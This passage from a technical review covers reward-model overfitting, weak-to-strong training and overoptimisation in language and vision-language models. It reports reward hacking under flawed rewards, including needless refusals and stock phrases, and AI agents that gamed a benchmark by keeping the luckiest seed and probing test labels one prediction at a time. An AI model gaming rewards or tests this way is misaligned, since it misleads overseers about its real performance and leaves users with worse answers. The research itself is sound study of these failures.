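| Anthropic Helpful | helpful | 115,396 | 56 | 59 |
| HelpSteer3 | helpful | 17,708 | 389 | 56 |
| UltraFeedback | helpful | 53,748 | 275 | 56 |
| Anthropic Harmless | harmless | 42,254 | 38 | 43 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless | 26,874 | 82 | 38 |
| RAIL | harmless | 7,862 | 47 | 34 |

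The labelling rules differ too. Anthropic's annotators picked the better answer, several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. But within each category, the chosen answer tends to be longer in either all of the datasets or none of them, unlike in POVID and RLHF-V. So a length preference that reverses between datasets can't explain poor transfer here.

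For each dataset, the team trained the teacher on half of the training pairs with their correct labels. The teacher then labelled the other half with probabilities, and the student trained on these. In one model family, Llama-3.2-1B taught Llama-3.1-8B, and in the other, Qwen3-1.7B taught Qwen3-8B. If the teacher gives probability $q$ to the first answer being better and the student gives $p$, the loss is

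$$\mathcal{L} = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

When the teacher predicts $q = 0.7$, a student that also predicts 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, while one that predicts 0.9 has a loss of 0.76. The loss is lowest when the student's prediction equals the teacher's, even on pairs the teacher gets wrong.

The team tested each student on held-out pairs from its source dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category, which neither the teacher nor the student had trained on. Six source datasets and two model families give 12 in-distribution tests and 24 out-of-distribution tests. The results are averages over three random seeds.

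### The net transfer score

Besides PGR, Le and colleagues use three measures that compare the student's accuracy with the teacher's, in percentage points:

- Raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the source dataset.
- Out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any loss on the source dataset.

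Suppose the teacher scores 70% on the source dataset and 60% on another, and the student scores 68% and 65%. The raw gain is −2 points and the out-of-distribution gain is 5 points. Subtracting the two points lost on the source dataset gives a net transfer score of 3. If the student had scored 72% on the source dataset, nothing would be subtracted and the net score would be 5.

These differences are easier to interpret than PGR, which becomes meaningless when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling was 88.05%. One student scored 89.20%, so its PGR was $1.23 / 0.08$, or 1,537.5%. The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is one pair. If the ceiling model had got two fewer pairs right, the same student would have had a large negative PGR.

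The net transfer score gives equal weight to a point lost on the source dataset and a point gained elsewhere, which makes sense only if developers care equally about both. It also measures a student's progress from its teacher's level, even when that level is low. The Llama teacher trained on HelpSteer3 scored 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing, so a student could gain eight points there and still be a poor reward model.

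### Better than the teacher, but still poor on new data

Le and colleagues compared standard weak-to-strong training with three alternatives. The first is Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, which encourages the student to keep its own predictions when they contradict the teacher's. The second is SEAM, an earlier method in which the pretrained strong model writes reasons based on general principles and the weak model uses them to choose the label. The third is Le and colleagues' own method, representation anchoring. The table shows the gains of Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, with net transfer scores in brackets.

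| Method | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.71 | 1.46 (1.46) | 4.80 (4.80) |
| Confidence loss | −2.12 | 8.06 (5.94) | 7.64 (5.52) |
| SEAM | −15.67 | 9.95 (−5.72) | 6.25 (−9.42) |
| Anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 (8.19) | 7.93 (7.93) |

SEAM transferred best to Anthropic Helpful but lost nearly 16 points on the source dataset. This may be because its labels reflect the strong model's general principles more than the preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators. But SEAM's average accuracy on new datasets was the lowest of the four methods, and with a Qwen student trained on RAIL, it scored 10.8 points below the teacher on Anthropic Harmless.

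The paper emphasises cases where a gain on the source dataset did not carry over. The student with the PGR of 1,537.5%, trained with the confidence loss, did 0.39 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Harmless. With standard training on Anthropic Harmless, a Qwen student gained 1.48 points there but only 0.52 on RAIL. Differences this small could easily be noise, since the test sets have 915 to 2,332 pairs. Students with standard training still usually beat their teachers on new data, winning 22 of the 24 out-of-distribution tests, tying one and losing one by 0.04 points.

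The larger problem is that student and teacher can both be inaccurate on new data. The standard Llama student, trained on the teacher's labels for HelpSteer3, scored 75.7% on that dataset but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. The same network scored 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful when trained on that dataset's correct labels, 18.2 points higher. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, so about 11.7 of the 18.2 points come from training on a different dataset and 6.6 from the teacher's labels.

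Le and colleagues did this calculation for every test. The table shows how far, on average, each method fell short of a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset itself.

| Method | Gap on source dataset | Gap on other datasets | Part of the latter due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
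| Anchoring | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

The remaining 5.22 points of each gap on other datasets would exist even with correct labels, so the change of dataset accounts for over 80% of the standard students' shortfall. As with the image-and-text reward models, high accuracy on one preference dataset poorly predicted accuracy on another.

In the paper's full accuracy figures, the drop from testing on another dataset depends heavily on the category. With correct labels, it averaged 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on either of the other two harmlessness datasets did better than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

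### Representation anchoring

Anchoring keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before fine-tuning. The team keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and gives it the same prompts and answers as the student. At each token of an answer, both networks produce a hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers from which the reward score is computed. For an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, the distance between the student's hidden states $h_t$ and the frozen copy's is

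$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \right\rVert^2 .$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\big(D(x,y_a) + D(x,y_b)\big),$$

where $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the two answers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. The team used $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. If every number in the hidden states had moved by 10, each $D$ would be 100 and the penalty would be 0.02, small beside the preference loss of 0.61 in the example above. Prompt tokens don't count towards the distance. The method added about 14% to training time in one typical run, and developers discard the frozen copy afterwards.

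Le and colleagues report that anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, made up of 10 of 12 raw gains, 13 of 24 out-of-distribution gains and 18 of 24 net transfer scores. These comparisons overlap, because the out-of-distribution gain and the net transfer score are identical whenever a student loses nothing on its source dataset, and anchored students never lost anything there. A few of anchoring's accuracies in the paper's appendix are lower than the main results imply. With the appendix figures, the total falls to 36 of 60, and anchoring transfers best in 11 of the 24 out-of-distribution tests.

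The team also tested how often the Llama reward models picked the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Anchoring raised the share from 45.2% to 48.9% when the source was HelpSteer3, and from 44.2% to 45.2% when it was Anthropic Helpful. Random picks would be right 25% of the time.

Anchoring failed most clearly in the Qwen family, where the anchored student trained on HelpSteer3 did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Changing the anchor's strength or layer did not fix this. Weak labels can't be the main reason, because the larger Qwen model also did 1.0 points worse than the small teacher when trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels. SEAM beat the teacher by 8.2 points in this test, but its performance on the source dataset again dropped sharply.

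### Does fine-tuning pull representations towards the source data?

Le and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already has broadly useful features for judging answers, and that fine-tuning on one dataset shifts its representations towards features specific to that dataset. They note that they have not shown this shift to be the only cause of poor transfer, since prompts, answers and labelling rules all changed at once.

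Several results fit this account. Standard training moved the middle and final layers furthest from the pretrained model, and anchoring generally reduced this movement. The team also froze the HelpSteer3-trained Llama models and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on their hidden states using correct HelpSteer3 labels. The probe was more accurate with the anchored model's hidden states than with the standard model's, by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback.

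Other ways of limiting fine-tuning also helped the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3:

| Method | HelpSteer3 gain | Anthropic Helpful gain | UltraFeedback gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Fewer trainable parameters | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

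But anchoring may simply stop the student from learning the teacher's mistakes, which would also explain most of this evidence. That would improve accuracy everywhere, and on average anchoring did raise accuracy about as much on the source datasets (1.1 points) as on the new ones (0.9). It also cut the gap due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. Early stopping should help for the same reason, given what Burns and colleagues saw during the first pass.

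The probe results also don't show whether fine-tuning destroyed useful information in the pretrained model, because they only compare fine-tuned models with one another. In Burns and colleagues' experiments on language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the pretrained model and 78% accurate after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Those tests involved no change of dataset, so they don't rule out a loss of features that matter on other datasets.

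Le and colleagues tried three anchor strengths. The weakest gave the highest or joint-highest accuracy in all nine tests, although stronger anchors kept the representations closer to the pretrained model. They conclude that the student needs some freedom to adapt. The drift measurements and the probe come from Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, the setting in which anchoring improved transfer most. Excluding that setting's two out-of-distribution tests lowers the average improvement on new datasets from 0.9 points to about 0.6.

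Anchoring a model trained on correct labels would be a more direct test. If drift itself harms transfer, anchoring should shrink the 5.22-point gap that weak labels did not cause. In an earlier experiment that comes close to this test, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 400,000 ordinary preference pairs, with no weak teacher. They kept the network's original text-generating output layer and continued to train it alongside the reward score, so that the shared hidden states stayed useful for writing text. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out pairs. It rose more on two outside datasets, from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment and from 71.2% to 73.4% on MT-Bench.

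Here the benefit was larger on new data, as the drift account predicts. Freezing the hidden states completely gave the worst results on all three datasets, so the pretrained features were not enough by themselves. Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that preserving pretrained features helps reward models transfer. They don't show how much of anchoring's own benefit comes from preserving those features and how much comes from ignoring the teacher's errors.

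### Teachers labelling unfamiliar data

Le and colleagues have the teacher label the kind of data it trained on, then test the student on a different kind. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead have teachers label data unlike their own training data, then test the student on the same kind of data that it trained on.

The RAVEN method uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. Suppose the difference in score between two answers is 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for three teachers. With equal weights, the combined difference is 0.5, which gives a preference probability of 0.62. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined difference is 1.25 and the probability is 0.78. Training alternates between updating the student and updating the weights, so teachers that agree with the student get more weight.

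To avoid reinforcing the student's early errors, RAVEN starts by weighting the teachers equally and trains only on examples on which they all agree. In the image experiments, the teacher that ended up with the most weight was usually the most accurate, although RAVEN did not use the correct labels.

For the preference experiment, Jeon and colleagues trained small Qwen reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and used them as teachers to label its harmlessness pairs. They then tuned a larger Qwen model on those labels with a variant of DPO. The ordinary DPO loss uses only the order of the two answers, so it cannot adjust the teachers' weights. The variant therefore multiplies the chosen and rejected terms by the teachers' preference probabilities. GPT-4o judged how often the tuned model's answers were more harmless than comparison answers.

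| Method | Win rate, teachers trained on helpfulness (%) | PGR (%) | Win rate, teachers trained on harmlessness (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 59.82 | – | 59.82 | – |
| One teacher | 61.38 | 21.8 | 61.49 | 23.3 |
| Three teachers, equal weights | 62.73 | 40.6 | 61.43 | 22.5 |
| RAVEN, three teachers | 64.04 | 58.9 | 63.60 | 52.8 |
| Strong model, correct labels | 66.98 | – | 66.98 | – |

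RAVEN did best in both settings, but the results don't show that unfamiliar data harmed ordinary weak-to-strong training. With one teacher, the win rate was almost the same whether the teacher had trained on helpfulness or harmlessness. However, students in the unfamiliar setting had three times as much tuning data, which may have hidden some harm. The paper's evidence of outright failure comes from image classification, where students did worse than their teachers on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

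In a second preference experiment, the teachers learned from comparisons of summaries and then labelled pairs of answers by which sounded more human. RAVEN raised the win rate from 67.9% with one teacher to 70.4%, compared with 83.0% with correct labels. Both experiments measure the tuned model's answers, so neither shows how accurately a reward model would rank pairs from a third dataset. RAVEN and anchoring address different problems, and developers could in principle combine them.

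### Methods that AI agents found by repeated testing

Training methods can also overfit to a benchmark. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to find better weak-to-strong methods for predicting chat preferences. The student models trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 as out-of-distribution data. Two researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23% after a week of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 97% after 800 total hours of work.

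The agents could submit unlimited predictions and see the resulting PGR, so they could tune their methods even to the out-of-distribution data. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, and some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time. New tasks were a better test of how well the methods generalized. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, about double the best human-tuned result on coding. The second-best method reached 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own preference data, the improvement was within the noise.

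Wen and colleagues also found that an out-of-distribution test can fail to reveal a shortcut. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, and an agent used this pattern without relying on the teacher at all. Methods that exploited such patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on the out-of-distribution test sets, because those sets contained the same patterns.

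## What happens when a vision-language model is optimised against an imperfect reward

Most of the tests described so far scored existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning changes the answers a model gives. It samples answers, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, which can lead to the overoptimisation described earlier even if the images, questions and labelling rules stay the same. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reward's error decision-dependent, because optimisation changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

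### A gold reward in place of people

To find when quality stops rising, researchers need ratings of new answers at many stages of optimisation. Human ratings on that scale are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model marked the one it scored higher as chosen. The team used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each proxy. They then scored the new answers with the gold model.

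The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the starting model. The gold score $R$ followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the losses grow. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, chosen only for illustration, the gold score is 1.15 at $n = 64$, peaks at 1.25 near $n = 1{,}400$ and falls to 1.16 at $n = 60{,}000$. The gold score is therefore almost the same as at $n = 64$ after nearly a thousand times as much sampling, although the proxy score is much higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly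 predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high scores then also selects for noise, so true quality rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers leaving the range of the training data. They infer this from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately.

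Two of their smaller results bear on overfitting. Training a proxy for four passes through the data instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while four times as much data raised it substantially. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. Held-out loss may therefore be a useful guide when all the training data comes from one source, as it did here. It was a poor guide for the reward models in earlier sections, which were trained on different datasets.

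Training the proxy on more data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. When $M$ increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy's results almost equally well. The paper's theory also implies that the distance developers let the model drift from its starting point should grow only in proportion to $\ln M$.

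In both studies the gold standard is a reward model too. If the gold and proxy models share a mistake, exploiting it raises both scores, so the curves may understate how much quality falls by human judgement. The same rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

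### Reward error and coverage

How much damage can a shift in answers do? Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, proved a limit that depends on two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error $L$ on its own training distribution. The other is a coverage coefficient $C$, which grows as the tuned model produces answers that were rare in that distribution. If $D_{\text{train}}$ and $D_{\text{tuned}}$ are the probabilities of a prompt and answer in the two settings, then

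$$\big|\text{average reward} - \text{average true quality}\big| \le C\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_{\text{tuned}}}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

Suppose 1% of the answers in the training distribution are padded, and the reward model overrates those by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 but scores all others perfectly. Then $L = 0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$ and $\sqrt{L} = 0.05$. Before tuning, $C = 1$, so the average reward can be wrong by at most 0.05. If tuning raises the share of padded answers to 50%, $C$ rises to about 5.02 and the limit to about 0.25. The actual average error rises from 0.005 to 0.25, even though the reward model hasn't changed, because half the answers are now overrated by 0.5.

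If the tuned model writes a kind of answer that never occurred in the training distribution, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no bound on the error. Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. With coefficients of 2 and 3, the error could be up to six times $\sqrt{L}$. A reward model scoring a heavily tuned model's answers to new questions can therefore do much worse than tests of either change alone suggest.

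The theorem gives an upper bound rather than a prediction, and developers can't easily calculate it because $L$ compares scores with true quality, which preference pairs do not directly reveal. Held-out pairwise accuracy is not a substitute for $L$. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers should collect preference data close to what the tuned model writes.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case. The team collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000, trained a reward model on them and used it to tune LLaVA. In preliminary runs, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the tuned model's answers. New comparisons of those answers would have addressed this directly, but the team considered them too costly. Instead, they gave the reward model five human-written captions of each COCO photograph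 to check answers against. They also penalised length, because tuned models tended to write longer answers with more hallucinations.

### Three rewards for safety questions

Developers increasingly replace learned reward models with cheaper automated checks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when such checks are incomplete. They trained Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Each model first learned from example answers and then went through reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

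- The outcome-only reward depended on whether the model refused and whether the question was labelled risky, but not on what the answer said.
- The answer-aware reward added points for sharing words with a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also gave points for naming things on a list of the image's contents, and subtracted points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

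The outcome-only reward encouraged refusal because of its point values. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless question earned 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5. If a question has probability $p$ of being risky, refusing earns $4.5p - 1.5$ points on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ exceeds one third. In the training set, 234 of 649 questions (36%) were risky, so a model that ignored every image and question would earn slightly more by always refusing than by always answering. The reward also subtracted 0.01 points per word. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes ten, this penalty lowers the threshold from one third to about 23%.

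After training, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the answers to 320 new questions. It labelled an answer as reward hacking if, for example, the answer refused needlessly, ignored the image or consisted of a stock phrase. The reward hacking rate is the share of the tuned model's answers with this label. The judge separately compared answers given before and after reinforcement learning, scoring them from 0 to 10, and the last two columns of the table come from those scores.

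| Model size | Hacking, outcome-only (%) | Hacking, answer-aware (%) | Hacking, evidence-aware (%) | Average score change, answer-aware | Answers that got worse, answer-aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | +0.21 | 40.0 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | +0.48 | 35.3 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | +0.01 | 41.7 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | +0.22 | 26.4 |

With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's reward rose throughout training while its average quality fell by 0.98 points. The 32B model hacked the reward less, but its quality still fell by 0.64 points, and 54.9% of its answers were worse than before. Only 18.3% counted as hacking, so at least a third of all its answers got worse without being labelled as hacking.

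The answer-aware reward improved average quality at every model size, though the gain for the 8B model was negligible. Some answers got worse, including 26.4% for the 32B model, but these can't all be counted as harm from training. Two answers sampled from an unchanged model would also differ in quality, so some would look worse by chance, and the paper doesn't report how often that happens.

Hacking became more common when Yao and colleagues added questions with an ambiguous level of risk. Under the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. This reward encouraged the extra refusals, since it gave 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and only 0.5 for answering it. But the rate also rose by 5.1 percentage points under the answer-aware reward, which favoured answering such questions.

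### Did training create the failures?

A hacking rate of 42.6% doesn't show how many of the failures came from reinforcement learning, because the model may have refused needlessly before. Yao and colleagues therefore calculate a second figure, the newly rewarded failure rate. It covers only the questions on which the tuned model's answer earned a higher reward than the earlier model's answer:

$$\text{newly rewarded failure rate} = P(\text{hacking} \mid r_{\text{after}} > r_{\text{before}}).$$

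Suppose the tuned model hacks on 40 of 100 questions, a hacking rate of 40%. Its reward rose on 50 of the questions, which include 30 of the 40 failures. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 30 of 50, or 60%, compared with 20% on the other 50 questions. Failure is more common where the reward rose, which is the opposite of what the reward is for. If the newly rewarded failure rate were below 40%, reward gains would mostly have gone to acceptable answers.

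The newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the overall hacking rate for the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, though by less under the answer-aware reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively created failures. The comparison is good evidence that the rewards favoured bad answers, but somewhat weaker evidence that the failures were new. A failure counts as newly rewarded even if the earlier answer to the same question was also hacking but received a lower reward. Counting only questions on which the earlier answer was acceptable would show whether training created the failures. The fall in average quality under the outcome-only reward is more direct evidence of harm, because it compares answers to the same questions before and after training.

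The training algorithm also affected how much damage a bad reward did. In a stress test, the team gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and subtracted a point for most other answers. GRPO, which scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same question, ended with hacking rates of 48–53%, while another algorithm, RLOO, ended at 67–68%. RLOO also raised the reward fastest, so GRPO may have hacked less only because it had moved less far by the end of training. Comparing the two at equal reward would separate the two explanations. Gao and colleagues found something similar for KL penalties, which in their runs acted like early stopping and did not improve the best trade-off between drift and quality.

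### Format rewards and visual evidence

When the 2B model was trained on chart questions with a reward for correct formatting alone, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, and the judge's average quality score fell. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because adding a constant to every reward would change the reward ratio without changing the training. The drop in the quality score is stronger evidence that most of the extra reward didn't reflect better answers.

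The reward that checked visual evidence gave slightly worse results on the safety questions than the answer-aware reward, as the table shows. The differences were 2.2 to 3.4 points, or about seven to eleven answers out of 320. Any one of them could be chance, but the direction was the same at all four sizes. The check only matched words, so a model could earn reward by naming objects without using them in its answer.

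On charts, Yao and colleagues replaced word matching with a vision-language model that judged whether an answer's claims matched the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the task changed along with the type of check. The same model also gave the visual rewards and later counted the hacking, so part of the drop could come from the trained model learning what this judge accepts.

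The other comparisons have a milder version of this problem. The judge belongs to the same family as the models it judged and may miss the same errors they do, and the study reports no large-scale human check. The judge also sees a reference answer when deciding, and the answer-aware reward gives credit for words in such answers. Some of that reward's advantage may come from responses that more closely resemble the reference.

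All these rewards were rules and automated checks rather than reward models trained on preference pairs, so they could not have overfitted to a preference dataset. The experiments show what happens when a model is optimised against a flawed reward, whatever the source of the flaw. A learned reward model that relies on a shortcut can be exploited in the same way. Best-of-64 selection with the RLHF-V reward model, which lowered MM-Vet scores, is a mild example.

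### Rewards that count only errors

A reward can be accurate about everything it measures and still make a model worse by leaving something out. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe images, with rewards based on labels of which objects were present or absent. When they penalised only the hallucination rate of the whole description, that rate fell to 4%, but coverage of the objects in the image fell sharply. Gunjal and colleagues had suspected this loss of detail, and here it was visible during training. When Long, Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded a combination of accuracy and coverage, coverage rose, but hallucination also rose, to 17%.

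Long and colleagues attribute part of the problem to GRPO and similar methods giving every word in a description the same credit or blame. If a description names nine real objects and one invented one, a penalty makes the nine correct mentions less likely too, so the safest policy is to mention little. GRPO reduced detailed descriptions from about 42 separate facts to 32, and a variant called DAPO reduced them to 24. Their own method scores each clause separately. It penalises clauses with an invented object, rewards those that name a new real object, and slightly penalises those with no checkable object to discourage vague filler.

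They also compared two sets of labels for the same training method. One was COCO's own annotation, and the other covered 160 kinds of object selected from the words the model used. The table shows results on COCO images scored with each set of labels, and on AMBER, which has different images and its own annotations.

| Labels used for the reward | Coverage, COCO labels (%) | Coverage, 160 labels (%) | Coverage, AMBER (%) | CHAIR per object, AMBER (%) |
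|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 64.3 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 4.9 |
| COCO's annotations | 78.8 | 52.0 | 66.1 | 4.6 |
| 160 kinds of object | 73.7 | 69.6 | 73.2 | 4.8 |

Training on COCO's labels raised coverage by 14.5 points on those labels but by only 1.5 on the wider list and 2.1 on AMBER, because the model had learned to name the objects that were rewarded. Training on the wider list raised coverage by 19.1 points on that list and by 9.2 on AMBER, so about half of the gain carried over. The fall in hallucination did not carry over to AMBER, where CHAIR hardly changed with either set of labels. On MMHal-Bench, whose questions are more varied, the hallucination rate did fall, from 39.6% to 33.3% with the wider list and to 34.4% with COCO's labels.

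### A reward that stayed accurate

Optimisation doesn't always make a reward unreliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a small text model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a reward equal to a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct. They recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers in a run was actually correct, so they could check the reward as the model's output changed. The estimates differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 points for a more conventional judge built from the same network. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, and the gap stayed flat throughout training.

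This check was easy because the questions had an answer key. Image descriptions rarely have one, so developers would need people or dense labels, such as those of Long and colleagues, to run the same comparison. The runs were also short, and Gao and colleagues' curves show that quality can rise for some time before it starts to fall.

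## Overfitting in vision-language models tuned directly on preference pairs

DPO has no separate reward model for the tuned model to exploit, but the tuned model can still learn unintended patterns from its preference pairs. Vision-language models tuned this way often invent fewer objects in captions but get worse at other tasks. Some researchers blame preference pairs that are too easy, others pairs that a model can learn to rank without using the image. Part of the measured drop in invented objects may come from captions that describe less.

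### Easy and hard pairs

Qiu and colleagues argue in *DA-DPO* that easy preference pairs contribute to overfitting. They tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90% of BPO, a dataset of about 180,000 preference pairs, and held out the other 10%. BPO's rejected answers come either from a model given a weakened image or from a language model that inserts errors into an answer.

BPO has no difficulty labels, so the team estimated difficulty with existing models. One estimate uses CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, and counts a pair as easy if the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one. Another compares the log-probabilities that LLaVA gives the two answers before tuning, and a third combines both estimates. The team used each estimate to divide the held-out pairs into four equal groups, then tracked the implicit reward in each group during training.

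Rewards stayed lower in the harder groups throughout. To put a number on the difference, Qiu and colleagues subtracted the hardest group's reward $R_{\text{hard}}$ from the easiest group's reward $R_{\text{easy}}$ and added up the result over all $T$ steps of training:

$$\text{area under gap} = \int_0^T \big(R_{\text{easy}}(t) - R_{\text{hard}}(t)\big)\,dt .$$

If the gap grows steadily from 0 to 1.2 over 300 steps, the area is 180. The area was smaller with DA-DPO, a modified version of DPO, than with plain DPO, and varied little across three random seeds. But the area depends on the size of the rewards as well as the balance between groups. Halving every reward would halve the area to 90, even though the model would still favour easy pairs in the same proportion.

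### How DA-DPO reweights the pairs

DA-DPO multiplies the difference between the two implicit rewards by a factor $k$, which depends on the pair's estimated difficulty. For each estimator, let $g$ be its score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over the dataset. The method then computes

$$\hat g = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g-\mu}{s}\right), \qquad k = 1 + w\,\hat g_{\text{CLIP}} + (1-w)\,\hat g_{\text{LLaVA}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln\sigma\big(k\,(r_c - r_r)\big),$$

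where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns each gap into a number between 0 and 1. The weight $w$ depends on how often each estimator prefers the chosen answer, and on BPO it came to 0.53. The factor $k$ therefore runs from about 1 for the hardest pairs to about 2 for the easiest.

Easy pairs get the larger factor because a larger $k$ makes the loss level off sooner. If $\Delta$ is the current difference in reward, training widens it with strength $k\,\sigma(-k\Delta)$. At the start, when $\Delta = 0$, this strength is 1.0 for the easiest pairs and 0.5 for the hardest. At $\Delta = 2$, it is 0.04 for the easiest and 0.12 for the hardest. The order reverses at a difference of about 0.88. Qiu and colleagues describe the method as giving less weight to easy pairs, but it gives them more weight until the model has learned to separate them.

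### Results with a fairer baseline

The formula complicates the comparison with plain DPO because $k$ averages about 1.5, which raises the effective value of $\beta$, the parameter that controls how closely the tuned model stays to its starting point. Qiu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2 for DA-DPO, which gives an effective average of about 0.3, but their main comparison uses a DPO model trained at 0.1. They report results for plain DPO at higher values, including 0.3, in an appendix.

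General benchmarks matter here because a test limited to image descriptions, such as Gunjal and colleagues' evaluation of their DPO variant, can't show whether the model lost other skills. In the table, GQA tests reasoning about photographs, SEED-Bench has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions about images, and the MME score covers perception.

| Measure | Better when | Untuned | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.3 | DA-DPO |
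|---|---|---|---|---|---|
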